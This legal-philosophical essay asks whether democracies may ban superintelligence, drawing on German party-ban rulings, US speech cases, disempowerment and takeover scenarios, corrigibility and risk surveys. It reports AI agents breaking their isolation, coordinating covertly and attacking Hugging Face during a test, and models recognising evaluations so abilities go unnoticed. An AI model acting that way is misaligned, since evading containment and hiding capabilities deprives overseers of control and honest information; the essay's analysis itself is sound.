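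In its *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, the Federal Constitutional Court begins its reasoning with a carbon budget. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and parliament had made this duty concrete by aiming to keep global warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. That limit implies a finite, though uncertain, amount of carbon dioxide that Germany may still emit. Every tonne emitted permanently uses up part of this budget, since nobody yet knows how to remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere on a large scale.

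As the budget shrinks, the same constitutional duty will require the state to restrict driving, heating and manufacturing ever more severely. A law that allows high emissions now therefore already limits people's freedom after 2030, even though it forbids them nothing today. The judges called this an "advance interference-like effect". They held that fundamental rights are "intertemporal guarantees of freedom", which protect people against a present generation that leaves nearly all the burden to the future.

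The Federal Constitutional Court's order was fairly modest, and its press release was accurately titled *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021). The judges left the emission amounts up to 2030 in force and required parliament to settle, by the end of 2022, how reductions would continue from 2031. They did not find that parliament had failed in its duty to protect life and health. The legislature could still decide how to tackle the risk and weigh the climate against other interests, but it had to do this itself, by statute. The court would not accept a procedure in which parliament merely approved government decrees, because it wanted the public debate that comes with legislation.

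The court did not need to call a stable climate a precondition of self-government, and it did not do so. Germans living under harsh emission rules in 2040 could still vote, form parties and rewrite those rules. Van den Bergh's exception does not apply, because the decision to allow emissions can be revoked even though the emissions themselves are irreversible. *Neubauer* protects future freedoms in general. The judges did cite, as a parallel, some of their earlier decisions on the right to vote, which arose from the euro crisis. The worry in those cases was that one parliament might commit so much money that later parliaments would have no real budget left to decide, which is much closer to premise 2.

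Supporters of an AI ban may find *Neubauer* attractive because superintelligence could restrict future freedom far more than carbon dioxide emissions do. The decision gives them some support, since it allows judges to treat a future loss of freedom as a present one when today's law irreversibly sets it in motion. It also requires the legislature to heed sufficiently reliable signs of serious or irreversible environmental harm, even when the science is uncertain.

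Two features of *Neubauer* make it less helpful to supporters of a ban. First, the future restrictions on Germans followed from a duty already in the constitution and a target that parliament had set. Without that basis, the same reasoning would extend to every pension promise and public debt. No constitution sets an amount of human control that may be lost, against which the effect of each new AI model could be measured. Second, the court made parliament plan ahead but did not forbid emissions. A judge who applied *Neubauer* faithfully to AI would probably ask for a statute explaining how the people will keep the final say as AI systems improve, which is much less than a ban.

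The decision did not end the argument over climate policy either. International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)* reports that Greenpeace, Germanwatch and 55,000 citizens, including Luisa Neubauer, have since brought a new case because they consider a 2024 amendment to the act too weak. Elected politicians still make the policy and citizens still contest it, as they should under a ruling meant to protect freedom.

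### Losing control to whoever controls the machine

Human disempowerment means a permanent loss of influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that people must have lost every realistic means of regaining it, and that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people who let AI run their railways and hospitals may still be able to replace it or change its instructions.

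On one view, superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if it did exactly what its owner wanted. Liberal democracy depends on nobody being able to overpower everybody else. A president needs generals who obey, and generals need soldiers. Suppose that the director of a research laboratory has sole control of a superintelligence that can out-plan any army and break into any network. Congress could order him to hand it over, but he could refuse. If he gave it to the president, the president would have the same power over Congress. Free elections would continue only for as long as the system's controller wanted them, so it would matter little whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built it.

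A superintelligence could threaten self-government in a way that the atomic bomb did not. The bomb gave the American government overwhelming force in 1945, and nobody used it to abolish Congress. A bomb can destroy a city, but anyone who wanted to rule a country with it would still have needed police officers, tax collectors and pilots, many of whom might have refused. A superintelligence could do most of these people's jobs, using machines for the physical ones.

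Saying "by default" makes a large assumption, that one controller gets far enough ahead of everyone else. If AI improved slowly, governments might see the danger and intervene. If several owners had superintelligences of similar strength, each might restrain the others. But medieval barons also restrained one another, and their peasants still had no vote. A balance among the owners protects everyone else only if the owners still need them or care about them.

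Developers might instead build a system that refuses any order to violate civil liberties. That would stop the ambitious director, but the system would then have the final say.

### Losing control without a takeover

The other route involves no malicious actor and possibly no sudden event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence governments, markets and culture explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because none of these systems has ever been able to run without human work and thought. The paper suggests that the implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

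AI could remove this implicit influence even if every system did what its user asked. Firms that replace people with cheaper and faster AI would tend to beat firms that don't, and states would feel similar pressure from rival states. This could happen without anyone wanting people to lose influence.

Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways a state depends on its citizens. It needs their taxes, so it has a reason to keep them productive. If AI produced most of the income, the government would have less to lose by neglecting them. It also needs people as police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might not refuse, and automated surveillance might stop the crowd from gathering. Finally, it needs people to write, interpret and enforce the law. If AI took over this work, the law might become too complicated for citizens to understand or challenge. They compare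 the result to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue and depend less on their people.

Voters could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would shift the burden of supporting people onto the state. People would already have lost their economic leverage over the government, and the government would have gained leverage over them because it paid for their food. Elections might continue throughout. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment "relative" when people stay comfortable, or even get richer, while their influence fades, and "absolute" when they struggle to meet basic needs.

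The historical evidence for this mechanism is suggestive but not strong. Von Knebel thinks that automation threatens democracy for similar reasons. Yet he finds little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy, and he doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason elites gave way. He also focused on transitions led by rulers, which probably makes the rulers' self-interest look more important than it was. He admits that democracy is young, that the samples are small, and that many other factors could explain the pattern.

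An explanation of why rulers granted the vote also doesn't establish that they would take it back. Norway found oil in 1969, when it was already a democracy, and has remained one. But Norway still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes, so its example can't show what a government would do if it didn't need its citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption seems fair to question, since a slow process gives people time to notice it, and a financial crisis or a political revolt might interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, because companies that profited from the change would use their money to influence policy and public opinion.

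Gradual disempowerment also fits premise 1 poorly, because nobody makes a single decision to abolish democracy. Parliament automates the tax office one year and the border police a few years later, and it could reverse each step at the time. At some point reversal becomes impossible, perhaps without anyone noticing. Treating a long series of measures as a single decision would rescue the premise, but a government could then condemn almost any measure as a step towards abolishing democracy. Kulveit and colleagues also think that AI could have these effects without any sudden jump in ability, so a ban on superintelligence might come too late to prevent much of the problem.

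### Extinction and dictatorship

Self-government requires human survival, so it would end if superintelligence killed everyone. But the objection to extinction doesn't depend on a theory of democracy, and a monarchy would have just as good a reason to ban superintelligence on that ground. The democratic argument adds only an answer to people who say that a majority may choose to take the risk. If everyone died, the outvoted minority would have no later vote in which to reverse the decision.

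Extinction is also the hardest outcome to establish. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, so evidence that AI could cause terrible harm is not yet evidence that it could cause extinction. Disempowerment is easier to establish in this respect, because it does not require anyone to die.

A human dictator armed with AI is much closer to what Loewenstein feared. Self-government would be gone even though a human was in control, so a ban that merely kept "humans" in charge would not prevent this outcome. It still makes sense to call this human disempowerment, since nearly all humans would have lost their influence.

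AI would mainly make such a regime last longer. When Franco died, his successors in Spain still needed the cooperation of ordinary Spaniards. A dictator with automated police would not need it, and his machines could keep enforcing his instructions after his death. von Knebel suggests that autocracies that no longer needed their people but still gave them basic services might be the most stable. If the dictator's hold really is permanent, this case satisfies premise 2 without philosophical difficulty.

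### A good ruler that nobody can remove

Suppose instead that a superintelligent system governs well. It cures diseases, prevents wars, treats people fairly and lets them say what they like. Elections continue as a kind of opinion survey. The system takes the results into account, but nobody can remove or overrule it.

These people don't govern themselves, because they can't revise a decision unless the system lets them. It is harder to say whether they have lost anything worth protecting. Many people would say that good government matters more than who governs. Elected governments have fought disastrous wars, protected slavery and let children die of diseases that were cheap to treat. Constitutions limit rulers largely because people can't trust rulers' judgement or motives, so a ruler with excellent judgement and motives would seem to need fewer limits. A parent has a strong reason to prefer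 rule by the system if their child would survive under it but die in a democracy.

The classic reply comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who called rule by people with superior knowledge "guardianship". As Rost (2026) summarises his objection in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than is practically possible, and no identifiable group has ever shown that it has them. This objection works well against philosopher-kings and party committees, but less well against a superintelligence, which might have the knowledge. Rost accepts that critics of guardianship would need a deeper argument in that case.

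The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer that an expert is entitled to be the boss. A doctor may know better than her patient what he should eat, but that does not entitle her to lock his fridge. Estlund is right about authority, though his argument will not persuade someone who thinks only outcomes matter.

Rost therefore also addresses the argument that AI rule would be justified by its good outcomes, which he considers the strongest case for it. He argues that people cannot know the outcomes are good without an independent way of judging them. This requires adequate measures, and judging whether the measures are adequate may require abilities that only the system has. The system could also influence those measures.

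This is convincing up to a point. People don't need superhuman abilities to notice that children are dying or that a war has started, but they would be much worse at noticing whether the system had sacrificed something subtler, such as their children's capacity to form their own opinions. Noticing a mistake is also of limited use if nobody can correct it. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should want the ability to remove a ruler as insurance, since the system's designers may have made a small error about human values that will matter in a hundred years.

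A reasonable person might still give up the insurance of being able to remove the ruler if the benefits were enormous and nearly certain. Premise 1 is consistent with this, because it allows a democracy to refuse such an offer without requiring it to. But under Premise 1, a people that prefers to go on governing itself, mistakes included, need not first prove that it would govern better than the machine.

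### A system that obeys elections but could stop

In the last and most difficult case, AI runs most of the ministries. Parties compete, newspapers criticise, and when voters change the government, the AI carries out the new policies promptly, probably better than the old civil service did. But it could stop obeying at any time, and nobody could then make it obey again.

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say these people are already unfree. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. On this view, a slave is unfree even if a kind master lets him do as he pleases. In Rost's summary, Pettit thinks a state's coercion avoids domination only if citizens have "equally shared control" over those in power. Citizens do not have that control if the system's obedience depends entirely on its own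 inclinations.

This reasoning doesn't imply that every democracy with an army is dominated, even though its generals could stage a coup tomorrow. The generals would need thousands of soldiers to join them and officials to keep working, and any of these people may refuse. Their power is dangerous, but other people's choices limit it, whereas the system in this example needs nobody's help.

Rost examines a system designed to be about as favourable to democracy as possible. A constitution limits its task, humans have the legal right to override or dissolve it, its mandate expires unless they renew it, and it at least tries to do its job. He applies six tests, most of which come from writing on legitimacy and institutions, and finds four failures that better engineering alone would not remove. People could not follow the system's reasons, so its authority would lack a public justification. They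 would be subject to domination. The system's mandate would tend to grow, because a legislature that saw it succeed at one task would keep giving it others. Everything would depend on a single system that might fail. Rost thinks clever institutions might deal with the growing mandate and the single point of failure, but the other two problems need new political theory.

He uses a comparison with central banks to explain why the ordinary checks might not work. A bank publishes its minutes, its officials testify before the legislature, and politicians choose their successors. If the minutes are obscure, a committee can still ask hard questions, and if the answers are poor, politicians can appoint somebody else. With a superintelligence these checks would fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge its performance for themselves. A committee that couldn't understand the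 minutes wouldn't understand the testimony either, and wouldn't know when to dismiss it.

One might object that Rost's result was inevitable. He takes his tests largely from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand and contest what their rulers do, and then applies them to something he has defined as beyond their understanding. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that central banks, for example, largely pass the test of accountability. So the tests aren't biased against every unelected body. But his result still depends heavily on his definition, and a superintelligence that could explain itself well enough for people to check its reasons would do considerably better. Rost acknowledges that several systems that monitored one another might too.

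The argument also depends on what "could stop obeying" means. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown. According to Rost, a superintelligence could be corrigible because it wants to be, because its design makes disobedience impossible, or because it isn't capable enough to get around its constraints. If it wants to be, people depend on its good will. If it isn't capable enough, it isn't really the superintelligence people were worried about. Nobody has demonstrated a design that would make disobedience impossible for a superintelligence. If engineers did, and humans could check and revise it, the system could no longer interfere at will, and Pettit's objection would lose most of its force.

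In the example, the people still have their influence. A citizen who had just helped vote out a bad government, and seen its policies change the next morning, would be puzzled to hear that she did not govern herself. This is not yet human disempowerment, though it may be only one step away. But the people have no security that their votes will still count next year.

Pettit's followers could reply that the insecurity is itself a loss of self-government, and that a democracy may refuse domination as such. That position is respectable, but it would make premise 2 too broad. A small country next to a nuclear-armed neighbour is also at the mercy of a power it could not stop, yet few people would say it has no self-government to protect. It seems better to treat the obedient system as a serious risk to self-government, and to weigh that risk by how likely the system is to stop obeying.

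### Whether AI could strengthen self-government

Some researchers have long hoped that AI would strengthen democracy rather than threaten it. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle et al., 2024) reviews early experiments with language models, several of which had encouraging results. In one, a model suggested more polite wording to Americans arguing about gun control. They accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and when they did, the conversations went better and people showed more respect for each other's right to disagree. In another, researchers trained a model to write statements that people with different opinions could all endorse, and participants preferred these to statements written by humans.

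Such tools improve self-government, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence can welcome them, since none of these experiments needed anything close to superintelligence. They are a good argument against banning AI in general.

A more ambitious version of this hope is harder to answer. Voters today have much less control than premise 2 may suggest. They can't read most of the laws that their representatives pass, lobbyists often get their way, and officials sometimes ignore their instructions. A superintelligence that explained every bill honestly and carried out decisions faithfully might give people more of the final say than they have ever had. It might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war that would otherwise kill most voters and end self-government. If so, someone could argue for building it on the grounds that self-government has preconditions worth protecting.

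Supporters of a ban can reply that a people that waits can usually build the system later, while one that builds it and loses control can't go back. This is a good reason for caution, but waiting can also be irreversible, because the war or the pandemic might come first. Which danger is greater depends on how likely each is, and analyzing the word "precondition" can't settle that.

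## How strong the evidence of a threat must be

Premise 3 is that the threat is well enough established to act on. Whether that is true depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to end human control, and partly on how likely this has to be before a democracy may restrict anyone's freedom. Judges have argued about the required likelihood since the 1950s, in cases about political parties and speeches. Their answers differ so much that the same evidence could easily satisfy one court but not another.

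### What judges have asked for

The West German government applied for a ban on the Communist Party in 1951. By the time the Federal Constitutional Court ruled five years later, the party had lost its seats in the federal parliament and sat in only two state parliaments. The court banned it anyway, holding that a party was unconstitutional if it had a settled programme of fighting the democratic order, even when, as far as anyone could judge, it had no prospect of achieving its aims in the foreseeable future.

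When the Federal Constitutional Court (1956) announced its verdict, it explained that it had to follow purely legal principles and could not consider political expediency. The government alone decided whether to ask for a ban. The job of weighing the danger therefore fell to the Communists' political opponents, and no judge checked the result.

The court changed its position in 2017, when it ruled on a request from the upper house of parliament to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD). The judges agreed that the NPD wanted an authoritarian state for ethnic Germans and was systematically working towards one. But the party had only about 5,000 members, had won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election, and held no seats in the federal or state parliaments. The judges unanimously refused the ban in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17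 January 2017* (2017). They expressly dropped the 1956 rule and required "specific and weighty indications" that the party's success was at least possible.

The court decides whether success is possible by looking at a party's members, money, votes, allies and methods, with particular weight given to violence. The standard is fairly low. The judges rejected the view that success must be probable, because the ban was meant to stop another Nazi party early.

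The European Court of Human Rights seems to require more. In 2003 it upheld Turkey's closure of Refah, an Islamist party that had recently led the country's government. The court required plausible evidence that the risk to democracy was "sufficiently imminent". Refah had won about 22 per cent of the vote in 1995 and stood at 38 per cent in a January 1997 poll, so it had a real chance of governing alone and carrying out its programme. The court did not fault Turkey for holding back while the danger was still vague, or for acting before Refah had taken power.

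The German judges claim that their standard is compatible with the European one. According to *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (Molier and Rijpkema, 2018), they reason that the European court lets each country take its own history into account, and that given Germany's history, a danger there is "sufficiently imminent" as soon as it is possible. This stretches the word "imminent" a long way. The NPD case gave the European court no chance to rule on this argument, because the party was not banned and so had nothing to appeal against.

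In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted a formula from Learned Hand, a lower-court judge, under which a court asks whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies restricting speech as far as necessary to avoid the danger. An unlikely outcome can therefore justify a restriction if it is bad enough. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, partly because he saw no evidence that the defendants' teaching had put the country in danger.

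The Supreme Court set a much stricter test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible revenge on the government. Since then, states have been able to punish advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed.

Rijpkema argues that a state should hold back from banning a party until the danger exceeds the harm a ban would do to democracy, such as leaving voters without their party. Until then, the state has a right to intervene but need not use it, much as a Dutch prosecutor may decide not to prosecute.

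Rijpkema gives one example of a state acting too early and one of a state acting too late. Turkey moved against the United Communist Party within days of its founding in 1990, before anyone could know whether it would become significant. In Algeria, the army cancelled an election in January 1992 because the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win it, and a civil war followed. Rijpkema lets the government choose a moment between these extremes, subject to a court's final decision. Nearly all of the difficult cases fall in that range, so his rule is more a way of thinking about timing than a test that anyone could apply mechanically.

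### The Dennis formula with numbers

Hand's formula is the easiest of these standards to put into numbers. He had used a similar one in 1947 to decide whether the owner of a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor should have kept someone on board. In symbols, a restriction is justified if

p × H > C,

where p is the probability of the harm, H is how bad the harm would be, and C is the cost of the restriction.

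Suppose that losing self-government would be 1,000 times as bad as a ban on superintelligence. The ban is then justified if the probability of that loss is above 0.1 per cent. This threshold is low, but perhaps not absurd, since people buy fire insurance even though their house will probably never burn down.

H has to be finite for the formula to work as a standard of evidence, though some people would object that 1,000 is far too small because losing self-government for good is infinitely bad. If H were infinite, any probability above zero would justify the ban, even one in a trillion. The same reasoning would justify banning every political party, because nobody can prove that any party has exactly zero chance of establishing a permanent dictatorship. It would also justify every other restriction proposed in the name of survival.

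The harm therefore has to be finite, however large. Nobody knows the right number, and 1,000 is only an illustration. But anyone who can justify a ban only by assuming the harm is a billion times as bad as the restriction should probably start to doubt the argument.

The formula also has a less obvious fault. It counts the whole risk, as if the restriction would remove it. Hand spoke of restricting speech as far as necessary to avoid the danger, which takes for granted that the restriction does avoid it. A real ban might not. Some country might refuse to join, or somebody might build a superintelligence in secret. If the risk is 10 per cent without a ban and 4 per cent with one, the ban is worth 6 percentage points, and the remaining 4 are no argument for it. The corrected formula is

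(p without the ban − p with the ban) × H > C.

Here are four cases, with the cost of the ban again set at 1:

| Risk without a ban | Risk with a ban | Harm | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |
| 10% | 4% | 12 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 12% | 1,000 | 100 | −20 |

A ban is justified when the result is above 1. All four bans are justified under the original formula, but only the one in the top row is justified under the corrected formula. The ban in the bottom row makes things worse, which could happen if careful companies obeyed it and careless ones took the lead.

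The correction does not solve the problem of infinite harm. If H is infinite, a ban that lowers the risk by a billionth of a percentage point is still justified, whatever finite harm the ban does. And if superintelligence might also prevent a permanent catastrophe, the ban's expected benefit and expected harm are both infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no answer.

How long the reduction lasts also matters. A ban that holds for ten years may only postpone the 6 points of risk, unless researchers use the time to make superintelligence safer. Supporters of a conditional ban hope they would, but someone has to estimate how likely that is too. So premise 3 can't be settled completely apart from premise 4, because what a 10 per cent risk justifies depends on how a ban would affect it.

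### What people know about the risk

Most of the risk estimates in public debate come from asking people. In the best-known survey, from late 2023, the research group AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. About 2,800 replied, roughly 15 per cent of those contacted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 5 per cent.

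AI Impacts also asked some respondents a question closer to premise 2, about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was again 5 per cent. Other respondents got almost the same question, except that it specified human *inability to control* advanced AI as the cause, and their median answer was 10 per cent. It makes little sense for the second figure to be higher, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so each respondent may have been consistent. But when a few extra words can double the result, it would be unwise to rest a law on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent.

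Individual experts have given higher figures. According to Scher and colleagues, Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. These estimates don't all concern the same event, since Amodei's wording would also cover a war or an engineered pandemic that left humans in charge. People also disagree about whether to trust a chief executive who says his product might be catastrophic, because he may be speaking against his own interest or advertising how powerful the product is.

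Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, and the figures they cite are mostly on the high side. They argue that even a 10 per cent risk of extinction is unacceptable, because society takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. This is a good argument for strict precautions but a weaker one for a ban, since most countries with nuclear power made reactors safer by licensing and inspecting them. Nuclear engineers also have decades of data about how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

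Professional forecasters are much less worried. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts argue for months with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. At the end, the median expert still gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a year or two, so it isn't clear how reliable they are about 2100. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. But a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI improves could still be right that people will keep control of it.

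The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. There are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so the numbers are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the figures are much less precise than they look. But a legislature that ignores them still has to decide whether to allow superintelligence, and it will rely on its own guess, probably one it hasn't written down.

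The behaviour of actual systems provides more direct evidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, was chaired by Bengio and drew on contributions from more than a hundred experts. It found that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving at some of them, such as working for long periods without help. It also found that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed. The report said that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was.

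In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. But they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

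This incident is the best evidence so far that a leading developer can lose control of its systems without noticing. But METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them, and there is no sign that they were seeking power over anyone. OpenAI then moved to contain them, and no government lost its ability to govern. The incident therefore makes one step towards human disempowerment, the failure of a developer's controls, much more credible, but it provides little evidence about whether people could ever lose control permanently.

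Forecasters also disagree on when systems capable of that might arrive. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring, the median expert did not expect artificial general intelligence until 2050, assuming it arrived this century. The institute used a demanding definition, which required AI to beat top professionals in nearly every job that is not mainly physical. Yann LeCun, one of the most prominent sceptics, still thinks that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September.

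### Which standards this evidence meets

The threat from superintelligence plainly fails the *Brandenburg* test, which requires both intent and imminence. Nobody is trying to end self-government, and on most forecasts its end is not imminent. A defender of a ban may fairly reply that *Brandenburg* protects speech and that building a machine is not speech, but the ban then needs some other standard.

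The 1956 rule does not help supporters of a ban, even though it required no prospect of success. The judges could do without evidence of danger only because they had evidence of hostile aims, and AI companies generally say that they want people to stay in control. Premise 1 also dropped the requirement of hostile intent. If the law required neither intent nor danger, a court would have nothing to examine, and a legislature could ban whatever it disliked.

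The evidence seems to meet the 2017 standard. Several companies have the money and the stated ambition to build superintelligence, existing systems have escaped their developer's controls, and many well-informed people think the result could be permanent. These indications are specific, and together they are fairly weighty. The case for banning the NPD failed the same test because the party, unlike the AI industry, had almost no means of achieving its aims.

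The German judges had to assess a future threat, as would anyone deciding whether to ban superintelligence, although the judges had an existing party to examine and superintelligence doesn't exist yet. They asked whether a small party might one day become strong enough to abolish democracy, and they treated its present resources as evidence.

It is less clear whether a ban would meet the European standard. Refah was already a party of government, and no AI system holds a comparable position. But "sufficiently imminent" allowed for more delay than the phrase suggests. The poll that gave Refah 38 per cent also forecast that it could win 67 per cent in an election about four years away. The judges cited this forecast, though they noted that polls are uncertain. On Clark's view, the decisive period for AI could also begin within a few years, but the median expert in the institute's survey expects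 it to be decades away. A court that took this disagreement seriously would probably find that supporters of a ban had not yet proved that the danger was imminent.

The evidence more than satisfies the original *Dennis* formula, mostly because the formula demands so little. With a harm of 1,000, even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is almost four times the threshold. The corrected formula depends on how far a ban would lower the risk, which none of these surveys measured. If a ban would remove three fifths of the risk, as in the example with 10 and 4 per cent, it would lower the superforecasters' estimate by about 0.23 percentage points, which justifies the ban if the harm is 1,000 but not if it is 100. It would lower the experts' 3 per cent by 1.8 points, which is enough in both cases. So the dispute between experts and superforecasters matters a great deal if one expects the harm to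 be very bad, but much less if one expects it to be enormous.

Of the serious standards, Rijpkema's rule is probably the most favourable to an AI ban, because a ban leaves every voter with their party and their vote. If the ban does little harm to democracy, a smaller danger can outweigh that harm. There would still be some harm. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would give inspectors physical access to AI chips and prohibit some kinds of research, and they concede that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk". Rijpkema's rule counts only harm to democracy, so a legislature would have to weigh lost medical discoveries and profits separately. As for timing, the AI industry is well past the stage of a newly founded party, but nobody has credible evidence that it has reached the stage of the Algerian election.

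Under Rawls's looser standard, a tolerant society may restrict the intolerant only when it believes "sincerely and with reason" that its security and its free institutions are in danger. *Against Militant Democracy* (Kouroutakis 2025) quotes this standard but opposes party bans. After July 2026, a person could reasonably believe that superintelligence poses such a danger. But LeCun can also sincerely and reasonably believe the opposite, and Rawls's standard doesn't help a legislature divided between the two views.

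### Whether waiting for imminence means waiting too long

Supporters of a ban can reply to anyone who demands an imminent danger that by then it may be too late to act. Vinson made this point in *Dennis*, where he wrote that a government need not wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". The German judges likewise reasoned that if they had to wait for a concrete danger, a party might already have become too strong for anyone to enforce a ban on it.

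The reply is more persuasive for AI than for parties. A party has to campaign in public, and its progress shows up in polls and elections, but an AI system that recognises tests might look harmless until it no longer needed to. Scher and colleagues also worry that once AI can do AI research, it might improve from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. The German court took longer than that to decide the Communist case. Scher and colleagues add that a ban will become harder to enforce as AI chips spread.

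Acting early can also reduce the harmful side effects of a ban. Molier and Rijpkema give the example of an anti-democratic party that holds 15 of 100 seats and has no prospect of joining a government. Judging only by the risk to democracy, a court can still wait. But the party already has many supporters who may resist a ban, so it may be too late to avoid harmful side effects. Something similar applies to AI companies, which have more money and more customers every year. The effect should be weaker, though, because a ban on superintelligence could let customers keep the tools they already use.

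But any government that wants to ban something can say it will be too late to act if it waits. The upper house could have said this about the NPD. If a danger is invisible until the last moment, the lack of evidence for it can look like a sign of it, and then no observation could count against a ban. Imminence is a crude requirement, but outsiders can check it more easily than they can check a minister's intuition about what will happen in ten years.

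A better approach is to ask when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. Suppose a kidnapper intends to kill his captive on Friday, and the captive can fight back only on Tuesday. Surely he may do so, even though the killing is not imminent. Imminence normally matters because someone who still has time usually has other options, but the captive has none. The Refah judgment fits this approach, since Turkey could hardly have closed Refah once the party governed alone.

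Supporters of a ban then have to show that the opportunity to prevent disaster is about to close, as well as that disaster is possible. For superintelligence, the opportunity would close when a company starts a project whose result nobody could stop, and nobody knows which project that will be. Clark's forecast implies that it could be one of the next few, whereas the institute's median suggests that legislatures have time to learn more. The July incident is a reason to act sooner, because OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done.

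Legislatures can also choose measures milder than a ban. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, recommended in 1999 that governments consider whether fines or the prosecution of individuals would be enough before they dissolve a party, as Kouroutakis notes. After the NPD judgment, Germany similarly amended its constitution so that the court could cut off state funding for a party that opposes the democratic order but has no realistic chance of overthrowing it. The court did this to the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, in 2024. Molier and Rijpkema mention the worry that losing its funding could destroy a party almost as effectively as a ban. Still, the principle that weaker evidence can support only weaker measures is sound.

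For AI, the obvious weaker measure is to make companies disclose what they know, since they hold most of the evidence about how their systems behave. The public first heard about the July attack from the victim. A law that required prompt reports of such incidents and gave outside testers access to unreleased systems would need far less justification than a ban. It would also make it harder for either side to keep relying on surveys from 2022 and 2023.

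## From banning parties to banning a technology

A democracy that faces a real threat still has to choose a suitable measure against it. Premise 4 is that a ban on development is a fitting and necessary response to the threat from superintelligence. Militant democrats designed their measures for political parties, and a research programme differs from a party in at least four ways. Some of these differences make a ban easier to justify, and others make it harder.

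### Judging effects instead of aims

Judges deciding whether to ban a party first look for its aims in its programme and its leaders' speeches. An AI company's stated aims are usually harmless, so a law against superintelligence has to rest on what a system could do to self-government.

A doctrine based on enmity would also target the wrong people, because it would apply to the Mindplex essayist but not to a well-meaning company with a hundred thousand chips. The essayist regards giving birth to our superintelligent "mind children" as a cosmic duty and feels bound to oppose any ban. He hopes that ordinary humans will remain relevant, but he comes closer to wanting a successor to humanity than most AI executives do in public. He also admits that people like him have little power.

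Militant democrats already have some experience of judging conduct. *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), by the political scientist Alexander Kirshner, sets out principles for deciding when a democracy may bar people from politics. Kirshner is concerned with groups that violate other people's rights, for example by keeping them away from the polls. According to Duke Today's *New Book Looks at Political Ethics of Undemocratic Groups and Democracy* (2013), his examples include the Nazis and, for roughly the century after the Civil War, the Democratic Party in the United States.

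Most Southern Democrats wanted white people to win elections, not to abolish elections altogether. In Texas the party let only white voters take part in its primaries, and because its candidates nearly always won, the primary was in effect the election. The Supreme Court ended this in *Smith v. Allwright* (1944). It did not dissolve the party or ask whether its leaders were enemies of democracy, and the Texas Democrats went on contesting elections without the white primary. A ban on superintelligence would work in much the same way. AI companies would survive and sell their other products, but they would have to stop developing superintelligence.

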